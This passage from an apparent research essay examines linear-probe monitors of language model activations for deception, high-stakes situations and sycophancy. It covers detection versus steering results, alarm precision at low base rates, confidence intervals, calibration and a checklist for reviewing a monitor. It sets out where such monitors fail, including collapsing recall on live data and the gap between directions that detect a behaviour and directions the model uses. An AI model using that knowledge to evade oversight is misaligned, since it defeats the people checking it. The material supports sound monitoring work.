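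The rest of the argument applies less well, because Rudin assumes data with meaningful features and favours sparse models on the grounds that people can handle only about seven items at once. A linear probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 4,096 weights, and the entries they apply to have no names. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable and that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Interpreting each weight separately also requires each input to have a meaning of its own. Even then, a weight depends on which other inputs the model has. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age.

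Another problem with the contributions of single activation entries is that they depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the weights are (1, 1). The entries then contribute 3 and 1, for a score of 4. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees doesn't change the score but can change the contributions to 4 and 0. If a model stores concepts as directions that involve many entries, neither set of contributions is more meaningful than the other.

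A linear probe does simple arithmetic on complex inputs, which come from a network with billions of parameters. A probe on a handful of sparse autoencoder features would come closer to what Rudin recommends, though someone would still have to check that the features match their labels.

### Why a good detector may not be a cause

If adding a probe's direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour, that is better evidence that the model uses the direction than any AUROC. But the directions that detect a behaviour best are often poor at changing it.

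Bajwa and Poesio paired two estimators (logistic regression and the difference of means) with three pooling rules (last token, mean and learned attention). They tested the probes on deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, all in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attention rule works only with logistic regression, so there were five probes. They used three of them to steer the model, scaling each direction so that one unit covers the gap between the two classes' average activations.

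To measure steering, they had the model read a transcript without the behaviour and asked it whether the behaviour was present. The effect is 0 if steering did not change the answer and 1 if it moved the answer as far as a transcript with the behaviour would. The table shows results on unfamiliar data, with steering at two units.

| Behaviour | Direction | AUROC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
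| Deception (role-playing) | Logistic, mean | 0.706 | 0.04 |
| | Difference of means, mean | 0.654 | 0.35 |
| | Logistic, attention | 0.657 | 0.21 |
| High stakes | Logistic, mean | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| | Difference of means, mean | 0.737 | 1.34 |
| | Logistic, attention | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | Logistic, mean | 0.825 | 0.07 or less |
| | Difference of means, mean | 0.802 | 0.40 |
| | Logistic, attention | 0.861 | 0.77 |

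For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was best at detection and the difference of means was best at steering. For sycophancy, the difference of means at the last token was the best of the five detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the attention probe was best at steering.

The reversal may come more from pooling than from the estimators. The sycophantic and candid replies differ mainly in their final word, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the difference. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with a last-token direction, their best sycophancy detector, so they don't know how well it would have steered. Among the three directions they steered with, the attention probe was best at both tasks.

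Steering can also have different effects on the model's judgement of a transcript and on what it writes. When another language model graded the steered replies from 1 to 10, most grades on unfamiliar data barely moved. The difference-of-means direction had an effect of 1.34 on judgements about high stakes, but raised the grade only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, one unit of the same kind of direction raised the grade from 1.04 to 9.42, but it moved the model's judgement the wrong way and made the replies much less coherent.

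The best layer for detection can also differ from the best layer for steering. Detection of high stakes and sycophancy worked best at layers 20 and 19, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar gap in models that also process images and sound. The paper suggests that a probe works best once the model has fully formed the representation, but steering works best earlier, before the model has determined its next token.

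The correction from Haufe and colleagues helps to explain why the directions differ. Part of a classifier's weight vector exists only to cancel noise. This improves detection, but adding that part to an activation pushes the model along dimensions unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a range of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction that avoids noisy dimensions, and a large λ gives nearly the difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, detection worked best with λ near the average variance of an activation entry. Steering worked best with λ 10 to 316 times that variance. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

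The difference of means doesn't always identify a cause of the model's behaviour. When Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B about invented entities, the model often made up an answer. The difference of means between real and invented entities separated the two perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its JSON output in formatting marks, one direction both detected and controlled it.

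A monitor only has to raise an alarm, so the direction it reads doesn't need to be causal. But a team that wants to suppress deception by removing the direction its probe found, or to claim that the model uses that direction, needs to test whether removing it changes the model's replies.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 harmful conversations and flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

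precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct at the same recall. Sending the alarms to a larger model in a cascade makes the workload easier to manage, but someone still has to decide how many alarms the team can handle.

Showing that a monitor's false positive rate is as low as 0.009% takes a lot of harmless data. If a monitor raises no alarms on n independent harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.009% requires about 33,000 conversations without an alarm. With fewer than 100 harmless conversations, as in some of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets, a single alarm puts the measured rate above 1%.

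Recall can also be much lower in use than in testing. When Bajwa and Poesio tested their mean-pooled logistic probe for high stakes on real conversations instead of familiar data, its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.774. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 86% to 5%, even with a new threshold set for the new data. At that recall, the monitor in the example would catch 5 of the 100 harmful conversations and still raise 9,999 false alarms.

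Recall itself is uncertain when positives are few. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 harmful test cases, its measured recall is p = 0.9. The usual approximation, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a monitor catches 18 of 20 harmful test cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%, so it might miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of harmful cases. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, and transcripts from the same scenario are not.

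The threshold has its own sampling error. If a builder has 200 harmless examples and sets the threshold to flag the top two, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 20,000 examples and the top 200 flagged, the range narrows to about 0.9% to 1.1%. This applies equally to linear and neural scores, provided the examples resemble live traffic and were not used in training. Harmless examples are usually plentiful, so a builder with only a few positive examples can still set a reliable threshold.

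### Turning scores into probabilities

A score is calibrated if, of all the conversations that receive a probability of 80%, about 80% are harmful. Raw scores rarely have this property. The difference of means gives scores on an arbitrary scale, and a logistic regression or MLP that fits its training set perfectly is usually overconfident on new data. A common correction fits two numbers, α and β, on labelled examples that the readout has not seen:

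probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αs + β)))

With a positive α, this keeps the order of the scores, so AUROC does not change.

A slope and an offset are often enough to calibrate a linear readout. The logistic formula that uses them is exactly right if the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance in the two classes, and a weighted sum of thousands of entries is often roughly normal. An MLP's scores can pile up at the extremes or have an irregular shape, and correcting that requires a more flexible curve and more labels. The scale of an MLP's scores can also change with the random seed, so the builder has to calibrate the version that will run.

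With 20 positives, a builder can hardly set any aside just for calibration, but can fit α and β to the pooled cross-validated scores of all the examples. This works best if the readouts from different folds have similar scales, which is more likely for a well-regularised linear probe than for an MLP. Even then, α will be uncertain.

The builder also has to correct for the base rate. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, and gives a new conversation a 99% probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 live conversations is harmful, the odds become 99 to 9,999, and the probability is about 1%. The correction lowers β by log(9,999), or about 9.2. It assumes that scores within each class, harmful and harmless, have the same distribution in live traffic as in the test set, which is often false on unfamiliar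 data. If the monitor only needs to raise alarms, the builder can skip probabilities and set the threshold using scores on harmless traffic.

All these figures come from ordinary data, where nobody is trying to evade the monitor. People can game a score they understand, as Lipton notes of credit ratings, so the figures don't show how well a monitor would resist deliberate evasion.

### Reviewing a submitted monitor

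Someone who has to approve a monitor that another team built could ask for the following:

1. The definition of a positive example, who or what assigned the labels, and how often independent labellers agreed.
2. Results on sources that the builders held out completely, with the worst source reported separately.
3. Scores on the same data for a word-count classifier, a tuned linear probe with the same pooling and span, and the monitored model's own answer to a direct question.
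4. The number of independent positive cases in the test set, and a confidence interval for recall at the threshold that will be used.
5. The number and source of the harmless examples behind the threshold, including texts as long as the longest in live traffic.
6. The expected number of true and false alarms per day at a realistic base rate, and the name of whoever will read them.
7. The 50 highest-scoring harmless texts and the lowest-scoring harmful ones. The reviewer should read these personally, because a shortcut is often obvious once the mistakes are side by side.
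8. A second version trained on a different sample or with a different seed, and the share of alarms that both versions raise.
9. An intervention that changes the model's replies, if the builders claim that the monitor reads something the model uses. Large weights and a high AUROC are not enough.
10. A date or event, such as an update to the monitored model, after which the team will check the threshold again.
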